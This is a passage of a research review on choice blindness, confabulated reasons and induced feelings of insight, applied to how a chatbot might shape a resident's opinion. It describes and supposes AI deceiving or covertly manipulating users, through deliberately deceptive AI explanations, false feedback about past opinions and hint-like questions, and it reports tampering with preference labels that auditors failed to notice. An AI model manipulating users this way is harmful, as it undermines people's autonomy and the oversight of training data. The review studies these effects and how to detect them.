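The table exaggerates the effect of the trick, because people chose which answers to accept and probably accepted those they cared about least. The tablet picked at random which answers to alter, so the fairest comparison is between all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, and all the unaltered ones. That difference was 12 to 13 mm after a few minutes. After a week, it was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. Seeing false feedback once on a political question therefore still had a small effect a week later.

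The same problem affects the claim that arguing for a false answer strengthens it. Across all altered answers, participants who had to explain themselves moved only about 3 mm further than those who did not, a difference that could be chance in both experiments. The gap of about 10 mm appears only among accepted answers. Participants who had to explain themselves also corrected more answers (about 55%, against 45%), perhaps because looking for reasons reminded some of them what they really thought. If so, the answers they still accepted would tend to reflect more changeable opinions. But even if the additional people who made corrections would not have moved at all, removing them would raise the average shift from about 20 mm to only 24 mm, not to 30 mm. Explaining probably adds something, but the researchers' estimate of the gap is imprecise, with a plausible range of 3 to 16 mm.

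Among people who accepted a false answer, those who spent longer defending it did not move detectably further towards it, though explanations ranged from 36 seconds to over four minutes. In Stark and Perfect's experiments, by contrast, each additional improvement to someone else's idea made people more likely to claim it as their own. Among people who corrected the false answer, however, the longer they took, the further they later moved towards the false position. The researchers suspect, from informal observation, that many of them had begun to argue for it before changing course.

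### Overall judgements that did not change

People can accept several false answers without changing the general opinion those answers seem to support. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) asked people in New York, just before the 2016 American presidential election, to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. They then used the glued-paper trick to move the more extreme ratings towards the middle. The 69 people whose ratings were altered corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed. When the experimenter told them that most of their answers were "open-minded", 94% explained why, about the same as the 90% of the control group who justified their true scores. But they rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as the control group did. An online version with 498 people also found no clear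 change in which candidate participants favoured.

The Swedish result on voting was not replicated in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires during the 2015 presidential campaign, using trained magicians as interviewers. Participants detected 40% of the altered answers they discussed. None of those who had named a candidate at the start switched to another. If one in ten had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of seeing no switches would have been under 1%.

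The researchers also ran a version online, which 3,106 people completed. The software showed participants four of their answers again and, for 2,472 people, moved two of those answers just across the midpoint. They then read that an algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed. Of those with altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weaker test than the Swedish one because participants saw only two altered answers and did not add up the score themselves.

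The online version also asked people how certain they were of their vote only at the start, so the researchers would have missed anyone who became less sure without changing their vote. Participants in both countries who ignored the false score gave similar reasons. In Buenos Aires, some described strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what mattered to them. About half of the Swedes who did not shift cited their ideology or how they had voted before. Party loyalty seems to protect people's votes more than their opinions on issues like the petrol tax.

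### Lower confidence in altered answers

The online experiment in Argentina also produced a possible sign of influence that people do not report. Participants rated their confidence in an answer from 0 to 100 before they were asked whether they wanted to change it. Their confidence averaged 74.2 for altered answers they then kept, and 80.4 for unaltered answers at similar points on the answer scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that a separate brain mechanism monitors people's explanations without their knowing.

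There are more ordinary explanations. Some participants may have consciously felt that an answer looked odd, but not odd enough to change. The software also always altered the second and fourth answers, so their position may have mattered. Comparing them with the control group's second and fourth answers would show how much. Unnoticed switches also don't always lower confidence. Hall and colleagues mention that such switches had no effect on it in their earlier study of jam and tea.

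Even if the drop in confidence is real, it would do little to help detect influence on one person. In the Swedish surveys that Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018, confidence ratings had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the Argentine ratings varied as much and followed a bell curve, an auditor who flagged every answer rated below 77 would catch about 55% of the altered answers and wrongly flag about 45% of the others. If one answer in ten were altered, only about 12% of the flagged answers would be altered ones. The drop would be much easier to detect across a group. With about 240 altered and 240 unaltered answers, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in average confidence, but would need to know that the unaltered answers were comparable and that nobody had altered them.

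Comparing each person's confidence across their own answers gives a clearer result, though much of it may come from where the software put the marks. Of the 816 participants who kept both altered answers, 60% were less confident in those two than in their two unaltered ones. Judging by the reported p-value, this means that both altered answers ranked below both unaltered ones, which would happen by chance for only one person in six. However, the software displayed every altered answer at 40 or 60 on a scale of 100, and people tend to be less confident in moderate answers anyway.

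The signal may also be missing in the cases that matter most, when persuasion has succeeded. Confidence presumably drops because the displayed answer conflicts with what the person thinks. If a chatbot has persuaded the resident that deliveries make the street plan unworkable, her answer matches her opinion, and she has no reason to feel unsure.

### Noticing without saying so

One objection to all of these experiments is that participants noticed the changes but were too polite or embarrassed to say so. The Lund researchers tried to make corrections easy by promising not to judge or argue with participants' opinions, and participants could also say they had ticked the wrong box. In the later interviews, people who had just defended the opposite of their own views had a strong incentive to say they had suspected something. The shift in answers a week later also counts against the objection,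 because someone who had noticed a false answer and kept quiet would have little reason to move towards it on a new form.

Removing the experimenter has had mixed effects. Americans corrected 41% of altered answers online, compared with 12% in person, which is consistent with the objection. But the online instructions also encouraged people to recheck their answers, and Strandberg and colleagues note that people expect errors from software but not from paper. In Argentina, people wanted to change 45% of altered answers online, close to the 40% they detected in person.

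*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) tested the objection more directly, on the premise that autistic people are less susceptible to social pressure. In a computer task with faces, 18 autistic adults detected switches about as often as 32 non-autistic adults. However, the groups were small, and neither detected more than two of the five switches on average, so a difference between them would have been hard to see.

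A correction does not always mean that someone detected an alteration. In the Argentine online experiment, people also wanted to change about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered. Half of the answers that participants in the treatment group reviewed were altered. About 87% of the answers they asked to change had been altered, but only about 63% of the answers they kept were unaltered. People also sometimes reject what they really chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect movement.

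Even people who correct an altered answer rarely realise that someone has interfered with it. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, sorted the reasons participants gave for their corrections. In 37% of cases participants thought they had misunderstood something, in 34% they blamed the equipment, and in 29% they believed they had just changed their minds. Corrected answers were on average within 10 points of the original ones, so participants who believed they had changed their minds had typically returned to roughly their old opinion.

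### Weak opinions and open alterations

Another objection, that the trick works only on opinions people barely hold, is partly right. In the 2019 study, 118 people corrected 58% of their altered answers, and the more extreme an answer had been, the more likely they were to correct it. Nothing else the researchers measured clearly predicted corrections, including how important people said the issue was and how interested they were in politics, so how much a person says she cares about a subject is a poor guide to whether she would notice a change. In the moral survey, people missed about 31% of the reversals even when they had originally given an extreme answer of 1 or 9. The resident was undecided about the street plan, which would have made her easier to fool than most.

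A different challenge is that the deception may be unnecessary. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues asked 145 students about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful. Each student then explained three answers. One group explained their real answers, a second explained answers that the researchers had secretly changed to show less avoidance, and a third explained answers changed in the same way but knew about the change. Of the deceived students, 80% did not notice the change.

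A week later, both groups with changed answers reported less avoidance on those three items, though not on the rest of the questionnaire. The researchers found no large difference between the deceived students and those who knew, but with fewer than 50 students per group on average, they could easily have missed a moderate one. The students may also have been happy to argue for a healthier attitude, so the result might not carry over to a political opinion they dislike. Olson and colleagues suggest that the change comes both from believing the answer is one's own and from producing reasons for it, and that producing reasons can change a person's mind even when she knows someone else altered her answer.

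### False feedback and arguments

The resident's chatbot gave her a reason to oppose the street plan, and she could have rejected that reason after asking the shopkeepers when their deliveries arrive. The Lund experimenters instead gave participants false evidence about their own opinions, and the participants supplied the arguments themselves. A chatbot would be doing the same if it falsely told the resident that she had opposed the plan when they discussed it last month. Researchers have since extended the method to people's reasons and to the preferences of annotators who rate AI responses.

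A person who sees her mark on a paper form has good reason to think she put it there, because almost nobody has seen the answers on such a form change by themselves. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people weigh this evidence against their memory of their original answer. If they gave both equal weight, they would end up about halfway between the original answer and the false one, which is roughly where participants who accepted false answers stood a few minutes later.

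The two kinds of influence also leave different evidence for an auditor. An auditor can detect false feedback by checking it against an untouched copy of the original answers, provided that the person who altered them does not control the only copy. If the resident was instead given an argument, accurate records of her opinion before and after the conversation would show that she had changed her mind, but not whether she would also have changed it after an even-handed conversation.

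## Misattributed reasons and swapped preferences

Two of the Lund experimenters, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, later worked on an experiment in which participants read an argument they had written a few minutes earlier, presented as a stranger's. More than half of those who believed it was a stranger's rejected it. If people are stricter with arguments they think are someone else's, the resident may be too lenient with the chatbot's point about deliveries once she thinks it is hers.

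### Reading one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people in the United States five logic problems, each a syllogism with one premise left unstated. Participants chose which of five answers was valid and wrote down why. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds.

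On the fourth problem, the researchers told participants who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and told those who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong one. They presented each participant's real answer and argument as another participant's.

Afterwards, the researchers described the switch and asked who had noticed it. They excluded everyone who said yes, which left 108 people whose reactions they could classify. In a second experiment with 174 people, 86 remained.

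| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Of the rest, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

Some of the people who said they had noticed were probably mistaken. Only 32% of them in the first experiment, and 40% in the second, could identify which of the five problems the researchers had altered, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Fear of losing their pay does not seem to have kept others quiet. In the second experiment, the researchers promised half the participants that they would be paid whatever they said, and a similar share of them reported the switch (48%, against 44% of the other half).

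Participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they were not simply hostile to strangers' arguments. In both experiments, their share of right answers on the altered problem rose by about 21 percentage points.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer as they wrote. Of the 86 people who later missed the switch, 19 changed their answer, and they did so about as often when they had been right (24%) as when they had been wrong (20%). Writing a justification did not help them tell a good answer from a bad one, but many of them rejected the same bad justification when they thought a stranger had written it.

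Trouche and colleagues connect this to a theory that people reason best in discussion. A speaker can open with a weak argument because listeners who disagree will point out its flaws, and the speaker can then improve it. This process fails if a listener, who is supposed to look for flaws, mistakes the speaker's argument for her own.

The experiments support that last step only by inference, because nobody in them mistook a stranger's argument for their own. Participants who thought the argument was a stranger's also thought they had given a different answer themselves, so the experiments can't separate the effects of these two beliefs. Earlier research had found that people examine an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, whoever made it. The resident might therefore examine the point about deliveries less carefully just because she now opposes the street plan, even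 if she remembers that the chatbot raised it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could tell people their real answer and vary only who had supposedly written the argument for it.

The difference between good and bad arguments also has more than one possible explanation. Participants who had been wrong saw the right answer shown as their own, and some may have kept it because they now saw it was right, without studying the argument against it. Those who had been right were also more likely to say they had noticed the switch (64% compared with 41% in the first experiment), so the people with good arguments who didn't report noticing it may have understood those arguments less well than most.

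### Swapped preferences between AI responses

The Lund group had also looked in people's explanations for signs that a choice was not theirs. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, asked 80 people to choose between pairs of faces and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swaps that nobody had reported. They encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer explanations contained more signs. They counted different kinds of words and used software to compare the texts' meanings, but found very few differences between the two sets.

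Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, checked whether people's explanations of their choices fitted the option they had chosen or the one they had rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses like those developers use to tune chatbots. After ten of the choices, a page showed a response and asked them to justify selecting it. On six of these pages, it was the response they had selected. On the other four, it was the one they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

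Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. The table shows how Wu classified all 200 justifications.

| Type | What the participant wrote about | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Accepted | The swapped response | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped response contained |
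| Recall | The response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
| Generic | Nothing specific to either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The accepted type is the clearest case of confabulation. One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose a response about the planet Venus appearing as a bright star at dawn. The page then displayed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant called this "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness. That cannot be why they chose the first response, which didn't make that claim.

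The 9% probably understates how many swaps people noticed. Wu counted only explicit objections, so a participant who criticised the displayed response without saying that it was the wrong one was recorded as having missed the swap. Nine people who never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

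Wu altered only what participants saw, but real preference data can also contain errors. Correcting a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. No one noticed the error until months after the dataset's release, when someone inspected the data by hand. To test whether an auditor would notice such errors, Wu reversed some of the labels in another dataset and trained models to predict which response people preferred. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for an auditor to suspect a problem. As with the altered surveys, the auditor needs a clean copy of the data to detect the change. Comparing the model with one trained on the original labels revealed the problem in 64% of tests, and in all of them when 20% of the labels were reversed.

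### Reasons that fit the original choice

The recall type is the most interesting for detection because it might let an auditor find a false record in a person's own words. Wu calls it evidence of implicit detection, meaning that participants' memory of the original response shaped what they wrote even though they could not identify the swap.

A simpler explanation is that these participants never read the displayed response. They had just compared two texts and probably had a reason in mind. The page appeared within a second, under a heading that labeled the response as their choice, so they had little need to reread it before typing. If they skipped it, they remembered their reason and did not detect the swap, even unconsciously. Eye tracking would show whether they had read the page.

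Others may have noticed the swap and given reasons for their original choice without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of silence is common. The researchers asked 64 people in Germany to choose from pairs of colour photographs or black-and-white faces on a computer, and swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. Participants reported 58% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and picked out about two-thirds of the swaps they had not reported (83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces). Their pupils also widened during swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, which suggests surprise. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never reported a swap had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

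Picking out a pair later does not prove that someone noticed the swap at the time, since seeing both pictures again may have helped them work it out. Detection rates also depend on how explanations are coded. Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as detected if the explanation clearly referred to the original choice. Under that rule, up to 87 of Wu's 200 swaps (43.5%) would count as detected, instead of 9%.

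It is also uncertain how many justifications belong in the recall category. Language models did the initial sorting, and Wu's procedure included a manual check. A second round of language-model raters then reviewed the accepted category and reclassified 13 justifications, but the recall category had no similar review. A more serious problem is that the classification covered only swapped trials. Two responses to the same question often share content, so a rater will sometimes match a justification to the wrong one. Participants also wrote roughly 300 justifications for unaltered choices. If raters had classified these too and matched, say, 15% to the rejected response, a similar share of the swapped trials could be in the wrong category.

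The 200 justifications came from only 50 people, so the estimate of the recall share is imprecise. If the justifications were independent, the share would plausibly lie between 28% and 41%. If each person always wrote the same type, the range would be about 21% to 48%. Even 21% is a substantial minority, so it is fairly likely that many participants kept their original reason when the page contradicted it. There is only weak evidence that they did so through a memory they were unaware of.

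### Reasons supplied by an AI

Several experiments have tested what reasons do to people's opinions when an AI openly supplies them.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. The system also gave some participants an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. Some of the labels and explanations were deliberately wrong.

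A wrong label from the AI alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32, so the label accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong labels did. For false headlines, participants' ratings were 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the label, which shows that they paid some attention to the quality of the reasons. This fits the finding that people can judge arguments critically when they know the arguments are not their own.

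The title's claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared how far ratings moved in either direction. A person who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

Evidence is mixed on whether an AI's reasons matter in moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Before answering, some participants heard recorded answers presented as an AI's, and others heard answers from six actors on a video call. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right. Adding a sentence or two of moral reasoning significantly increased the AI's influence, by about 0.8 standard deviations, to a level similar to that of the six actors.

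Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that ChatGPT's advice swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. They asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70% of participants agreed that it was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. When the researchers removed the argument and left only the advice, the figures were 77% and 23%.

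The two results may differ because of how often participants heard the AI. The Russian participants listened to one objectionable answer after another, and some of those who heard no reasons concluded that the AI needed more training. Giving reasons may have helped the AI stay credible. The trolley participants received one piece of advice on a hard question, so they had less cause to doubt the AI. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's influence depends on the decision. Its advice generally had about as much effect as an expert's, but had none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

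Krügel and colleagues suspect that people accept moral advice because it relieves them of a hard choice, and only then look for a justification. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than others rated the same words from a "moral advisor", although they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. If Krügel and colleagues are right, a person might sincerely cite an AI's argument that played no part in persuading her. A transcript would show where she got the argument, but not that the advice would have persuaded her without it.

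### Who people think the reasons came from

Danry and colleagues recorded opinions within the session, while the AI's contribution was still fresh in participants' minds, and so did Venerina and colleagues. Neither team asked participants later whether the reasons were their own or the AI's.

One result from Danry and colleagues may still be relevant to whether people experience a belief as their own. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive AI explanation. The researchers treat these ratings as a measure of prior knowledge and suggest that overconfidence explains the result. But participants gave the ratings after the AI's feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable. Asking for the ratings before the feedback would test this.

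Venerina and colleagues interviewed some of their participants straight after the task and asked whether the final answers felt like their own. One person who had heard the AI's reasoning admitted to "something of a hint" but felt the answer was their own. But the question was about the decision, and a person can rightly call a decision their own while knowing that someone else supplied the reasons. Participants facing the AI also gave almost the same answers aloud as they wrote on a private form, whereas in the group with six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. The researchers conclude that the AI's reasoning had changed people's minds. People may also feel less need to hide their disagreement from a machine.

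The nearest evidence that people adopt an AI's position as their own comes from an earlier trolley experiment. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 people who had received advice whether they would have made the same judgement without it, and 80% said they would. That figure alone does not show that people underestimated the influence. In the bridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 25% when it advised against it. The advice must therefore have changed the judgement of at least 19% of these participants on average, close to the 20% who said they would have judged differently.

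The researchers' more telling test used each person's answer to reconstruct the judgements they would supposedly have made alone. If the people who reported an influence had been the ones affected, these judgements would no longer have depended on the advice. But when ChatGPT was the named source, the gap between those advised for and against did not shrink. Participants may have been roughly right about how common the influence was, but their answers did not identify whom it had affected. Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio had the same weakness. The finding concerns people's judgements, not the arguments behind them.

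There is only indirect evidence that people adopt an AI's reasoning and later claim it as their own. People revise their beliefs when an AI gives them reasons, and a week after working with a chatbot they claim many of its ideas as their own, at least on neutral problems. No experiment has yet shown a person changing her opinion because of an AI's argument and later sincerely saying she thought of that argument herself.

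## Feelings of insight produced by an experimenter

The resident might say she knows the point about deliveries is hers because she remembers when it came to her. The street plan had vaguely bothered her, and then she suddenly saw that the vans would have nowhere to stop. Psychologists call this sudden feeling that an answer has become clear and is right an insight experience, or "aha" moment. Experimenters have produced it with hints, lists of words and scrambled letters, and some of the people who felt it could not say what had helped them. The feeling therefore doesn't show that a person reached an idea unaided.

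### A sudden idea after a hint

In Maier's two-cord experiment, some people said the pendulum solution had just dawned on them, although Maier had set a cord swinging shortly before. They had already found easier ways to tie the cords together, and after each one he had told them to find another. Nisbett and Wilson describe one participant, a psychology professor, who attributed the solution to thoughts of swinging across a river and images of monkeys in trees, and who said that "the idea appeared complete."

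The professor may really have pictured the monkeys. Seeing a cord swing could have brought them to mind, and that image could have led to the idea of the pendulum. The account would then describe the experience accurately but omit what started it. Nisbett and Wilson also quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. As far as anyone knows, Poincaré had no hint, yet his description so closely resembles the professor's that a listener could not tell from the two accounts who had received help.

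Maier did not measure how strong the feeling of insight was, and not everyone described having one. One person said that the pendulum "was the only thing left", which sounds more like reaching the answer by elimination than by insight.

A chatbot could give a hint of this kind by asking a question. If it had asked the resident how goods reach the shops, she might have thought of deliveries within seconds and typed the word first. She would be right that she had the idea and that it came suddenly. She would also be the first to mention deliveries in the transcript, even if she would never have thought of them in an even-handed conversation.

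### Why people trust the feeling

People have good reason to trust aha moments, which usually come with correct answers. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people 30 puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage, Swiss, cake". After each answer, participants rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. The odds that the answer was right nearly doubled with each additional point. This is partly unsurprising, because the researchers had told participants to guess when they did not know, and people presumably feel little insight about a guess. But researchers have found the same tendency with anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks.

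Psychologist Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues proposed that people use the feeling of insight as a mental shortcut, the "Eureka heuristic", for deciding which ideas to trust. As McGuinness and colleagues explain it, the mind unconsciously tests possible solutions against what the person already knows, and an aha moment occurs when one fits. The feeling draws the person's attention to the idea and encourages her to act on it without working through it slowly.

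If this theory is right, the strength of the feeling depends on how well an idea fits what a person knows. The resident knows that shops need stock and that vans need somewhere to stop. The point about deliveries fits that knowledge equally well whether she or the chatbot thought of it, so the theory gives no reason to expect the feeling to differ.

The theory also predicts that the feeling will mislead people whose background beliefs are wrong. The mathematician John Nash, who once believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

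### Anagrams that make claims seem truer

The shortcut can also fail when the feeling of insight comes from something unrelated to the idea. In 2020, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tested this in *The dark side of Eureka* by asking 300 people to judge factual claims, some of which contained a scrambled word.

One claim read "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". A participant rearranges the letters, sees "lithium" and may feel a sudden moment of satisfaction. She has learned what the letters spell but nothing about how much lithium weighs. The claim is true, but "iliuthm is the heaviest of metals" could have given her the same feeling. If she then rates the claim as truer because of that feeling, she has made what psychologists call an aha misattribution, treating a feeling that came from solving the anagram as evidence for the claim.

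Participants gave higher truth ratings to claims whose anagrams they had solved, even when the claims were false. The effect was larger when they reported an aha moment (0.63 standard deviations). However, someone who already believes that lithium is the lightest metal will find the anagram easier to solve, so belief could lead to the solution as well as result from it. Comparing people randomly assigned to different procedures avoids this problem.

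Laukkonen's group made such a comparison in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), using 15 claims that are hard to prove either way, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" (illusion). Participants rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). The group recruited 3,000 people for the first experiment, which gave much the same result as the 2020 study. For the second, the group recruited 1,564 people and varied when they solved the anagrams.

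| When participants solved the anagram | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| While reading the claim | 6.94 |
| Ten seconds before reading the claim | 5.98 |
| After rating the claim (an anagram from a different claim) | 5.97 |
| After rating all the claims | 5.90 |

Solving the anagram while reading raised the rating by about one point, or half a standard deviation, and a ten-second gap removed the effect. The researchers conclude that the insight and the claim have to coincide. But the first two groups also differed in another way. People in the first group solved the anagram inside an unfinished sentence, while those in the second solved it on its own and later read the complete claim. Filling in a missing word might make a sentence more convincing regardless of timing. Testing a group that solved the anagram separately and read the claim immediately afterwards would show which difference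 mattered.

The aha moments themselves explain less than half of the increase. People who solved anagrams while reading reported an aha moment for 44% of the claims and rated those claims 7.54 on average, compared with 6.60 for the rest. Even the claims without an aha moment scored about 0.6 points higher than claims did when people solved the anagrams later. Participants also reported their aha moments after judging the claim, so finding a claim convincing may have led some of them to report one. The researchers reply that aha moments were about as common for the least believable claims as for the most believable.

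The second experiment also lost many participants because the researchers excluded people who had solved all or none of the anagrams, or who had reported an aha moment every time or never. They report analysing 676 people, but the sizes of the four groups add up to 559. Because they excluded people after assigning them to groups, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

The effect could be used to persuade people, whatever its exact size. Laukkonen's group point to QAnon, a conspiracy theory that spread through vague clues that followers pieced together themselves. In a digest for the British Psychological Society, Matthew Warren suggests that advertisements containing small riddles may work similarly. Neither tested this. In both examples, the insight is about the message itself, so it might persuade people more than an irrelevant anagram does.

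### Leading people to a wrong answer

The anagrams in those experiments led people to the right word. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) set out to produce false insights, which are aha moments that come with wrong answers.

In one experiment, 150 students memorised lists of ten related words. One list included "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", but not "gardener". Related words make "gardener" come to mind more easily, an effect called semantic priming. The students then solved four anagrams, one of which contained the letters of "endanger" in an order chosen to look like "gardener". The two words have the same letters, except that "endanger" has a second n and "gardener" has a second r. A student with gardening in mind could easily see the wrong word. The anagram disappeared when students pressed the space bar to answer, so they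 could not check the letters as they typed.

Students had false insights on 37% of these trick anagrams, compared with 7 to 9% of the other three kinds. A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the related list and the lookalike scramble both together and separately. People who saw both had false insights on 24% of the trick anagrams. The rate was 12% with the related list and an ordinary scramble, 7% with the lookalike scramble and a list of random words, and 9% with neither. Neither the related list nor the lookalike scramble raised the rate detectably on its own.

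The experimenters made one idea easy to think of, supplied something that nearly fitted it, and left participants to connect the two. They never showed anyone the word "gardener", so a search of everything participants saw would not find the answer they gave.

It is less clear that participants were unaware of the connection. Some may have noticed that answers often related to the list and deliberately looked for a gardening word. Grimmer and colleagues think this unlikely, because people reported aha moments and earlier research links these to unconscious processing. But someone who searches deliberately might still feel a flash of recognition when a word seems to fit, so the reports don't rule out a deliberate search. Asking people afterwards how they found each word would have helped, although their answers might have been no more reliable than those Maier got.

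### Weaker feelings for wrong answers

False insights feel slightly weaker than true ones on average, which suggests a way to detect them. Grimmer and colleagues asked participants to rate the strength of each aha moment from 1 to 10. True insights averaged 6.12 and false ones 5.81 in the first experiment, and 6.06 and 5.43 in the second. Nobody had told participants which answers were right, so feedback does not explain the difference.

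The difference is too small to be much use for judging a single idea. If the difference follows a bell curve across participants, about 59% of them in the first experiment and 64% in the second felt their true insights more strongly on average than their false ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even these figures compare averages over several answers, while a person judging one idea has only one feeling to go on.

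Magic tricks produce a larger difference in aha ratings between correct and wrong explanations, but the ratings are still hard to use for telling them apart. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students short films of a magician and asked them to work out how he did each trick. On a scale from 0 to 100, aha ratings averaged 66.5 for correct explanations and 52.3 for wrong ones. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong explanations (37%) scored above the average for correct ones. If about half of the 654 correct explanations did too, then 56% of the explanations above that average were wrong, compared with 63% of all explanations, so a strong aha feeling would have been only slight evidence that an explanation was correct.

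Danek and Wiley also looked for differences in the kind of feeling that came with correct and wrong explanations. They report that relief helped to predict aha ratings only for correct explanations, and surprise only for wrong ones, but the evidence for this contrast is weak. The standardised coefficient for relief was 0.09 for correct explanations and 0.05 for wrong ones, while for surprise it was 0.05 for correct explanations and 0.09 for wrong ones. Only the 0.09 coefficients were statistically significant, which does not show that they differ from the 0.05 coefficients.

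People may also hold on to a wrong answer that came with a strong feeling of insight. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants compared their answers with the correct ones. Aha ratings were higher for wrong answers that participants still marked as correct than for those they accepted as wrong. Chatbot users who believe they have made a scientific discovery could hold on to a mistake in the same way.

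### Right answers that came from someone else

Even a measure that perfectly separated true insights from false ones would not detect influence, because "true" here means only that the answer is correct. If the point about deliveries is a sound objection to the street plan, the resident's feeling would count as a true insight even if the chatbot had given her the idea.

Some of the true insights in Grimmer and colleagues' experiments were probably of this kind. One of the four anagrams in each set was a scrambled word from the list that participants had just memorised. In the second experiment, people who had seen the word solved 68% of these anagrams, compared with 46% of people who had memorised random words. By that comparison, about a third of these correct answers depended on the list. The researchers included any aha moments that came with these answers when they averaged the strength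 of true insights.

*Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) notes that people have reported aha moments when an experimenter showed them the solution to a problem they had failed to solve. Such reports also become more common when an irrelevant change suddenly makes thinking feel easier or improves a person's mood. The resident could therefore have had her moment of insight while reading the chatbot's message.

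In such cases a person could at least remember that someone had shown her the answer. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, Ammalainen and Moroshkina (2022) used hints that people could not report. They might notice a flicker on the screen but could not say what it showed. The study gave 98 Russian speakers 24 anagrams whose letters could also form a misleading word, one letter shorter than the answer. An English equivalent is LACDEN, which can be rearranged into "candle" but also contains the letters of "dance". Participants had 40 seconds for each anagram. After 10 seconds and again after 25, a picture appeared for about a sixtieth of a second, followed by a grey pattern that masked it. The picture showed the answer (a candle), the misleading word (dancing) or just a coloured square. The researchers discarded the few trials in which someone identified the picture.

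The true hints did not help participants solve more anagrams or solve them faster, but they nearly doubled the odds that participants said a correct solution had come to them suddenly instead of step by step. For example, if 60% of correct solutions felt sudden without a hint, about 74% would have felt sudden with one. An auditor who took suddenness as a sign of independent thought would therefore have been misled.

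True hints did not, however, detectably raise participants' ratings of the aha experience or of their certainty compared with no hint. In an earlier experiment, Bowden had also found that hints people could not report made solutions feel more sudden. Ammalainen and Moroshkina suggest that hints may affect the sense that an idea has popped up without affecting the accompanying excitement. Participants may also have found it easier to choose between "suddenly" and "step by step" than to use a rating scale.

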